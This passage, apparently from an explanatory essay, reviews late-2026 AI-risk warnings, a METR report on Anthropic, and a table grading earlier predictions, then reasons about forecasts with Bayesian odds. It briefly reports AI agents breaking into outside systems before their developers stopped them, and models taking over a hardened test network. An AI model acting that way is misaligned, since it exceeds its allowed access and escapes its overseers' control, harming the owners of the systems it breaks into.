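By November the warnings had become more urgent. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster that killed very large numbers of people, or an overthrow of the government, within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this an outlier, and reports that most people who fear such disasters thought they were more likely a few years away than a few months, but worth taking seriously even for 2027. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a member of Congress called for a pause in development after Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI.

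The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying the data could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most worried about AI risk, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

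Outsiders had also been unable to check the anonymous interviews in the State Department's report. METR depends on Anthropic's permission, so critics also doubt whether it can act as a check on the company. The public now has to trust METR and Anthropic that the hidden figures support the conclusion, while a government tester with a legal right to the data could at least check whether they do.

### How earlier claims have turned out

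Enough time has passed to compare several earlier claims with events. Each verdict in the table depends only on what the author predicted, not on whether the proposed policy was good.

| Claim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will significantly increase security risks by 2025, mostly by amplifying existing ones (UK government) | October 2023 | Models became much better at hacking by 2025, but officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September 2026 | Right about the kind of risk, probably early about the harm |
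| The idea that AI could cause human extinction is "massively, colossally dumb" (Ng) | October 2023 | Nothing that could confirm or refute it | Untested |
| Loss of control is science fiction (a common dismissal) | 2023–2024 | Agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and their developers later stopped them | Wrong about brief losses of control, untested for permanent ones |
| By about November 2026 AI will very likely have some dangerous abilities, such as catastrophic malware attacks (Harris and colleagues) | November 2023 | Two models took over a hardened test network, but no catastrophic attack is known | Largely right about hacking, though the wording is loose |
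| There is a 4% to 20% chance of an irreversible AI incident in 2024 (staff of AI labs) | December 2023 | No such incident is known | Barely tested |
| An AI catastrophe is unlikely within three years (House of Lords committee) | February 2024 | None is known by December 2026 | Right so far |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP are too dangerous to develop for now (example in the State Department's report) | February 2024 | Developers had trained over 30 models at GPT-4's scale by June 2025, with no known catastrophe | Probably too cautious |
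| No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy (AISI) | 2026 | Two models solved it by 1 December | Wrong |

The count of models at GPT-4's scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development. The count is a strong argument against using that line as a practical limit, because a ban would have stopped many useful models that did no catastrophic harm, but it is weaker evidence that such models were safe. If each of 30 models had independently had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. The record by itself therefore rules out only quite high risks per model, and tests of what the models could do are better evidence that the risk was low.

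The estimates for 2024 are even harder to grade. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe that year at 20% and another at 1%. The first gave a safe year a probability of 0.80, and the second gave it 0.99. When the year passed safely, the odds in favor of the first forecaster should have been multiplied by

0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81.

Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally credible should afterward have lowered the chance that the first was right from 50% to 45%. If both had repeated their forecasts every year, it would have taken about 14 safe years to reduce the odds in favor of the first forecaster to one in 20. If the first forecast had been 4% instead of 20%, it would have taken about 97 years. People who cite a year without catastrophe as proof of alarmism are therefore greatly overstating the evidence. A catastrophe would have been much stronger evidence, since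 it would have multiplied the odds in favor of the forecaster who said 20% by 20.

Smaller incidents can help settle the dispute, but only if people say beforehand what they expect. Suppose that in 2025 a worried person had put the chance of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face by the end of 2026 at 60%, and a skeptic had put it at 20%. The attack would have tripled the odds in favor of the worried person's view. If the skeptic had also said 60%, because they thought AI companies were careless, the attack would not have favored either view. Few people on either side wrote down such a number, so both sides can now say they expected the attack.

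The NCSC has made a forecast that will be easier to check. In November it said AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use that term to mean a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. If no such attack happens by then, the odds that a forecaster who said 85% was right, rather than a skeptic who said 30%, should fall to about a fifth of what they were.
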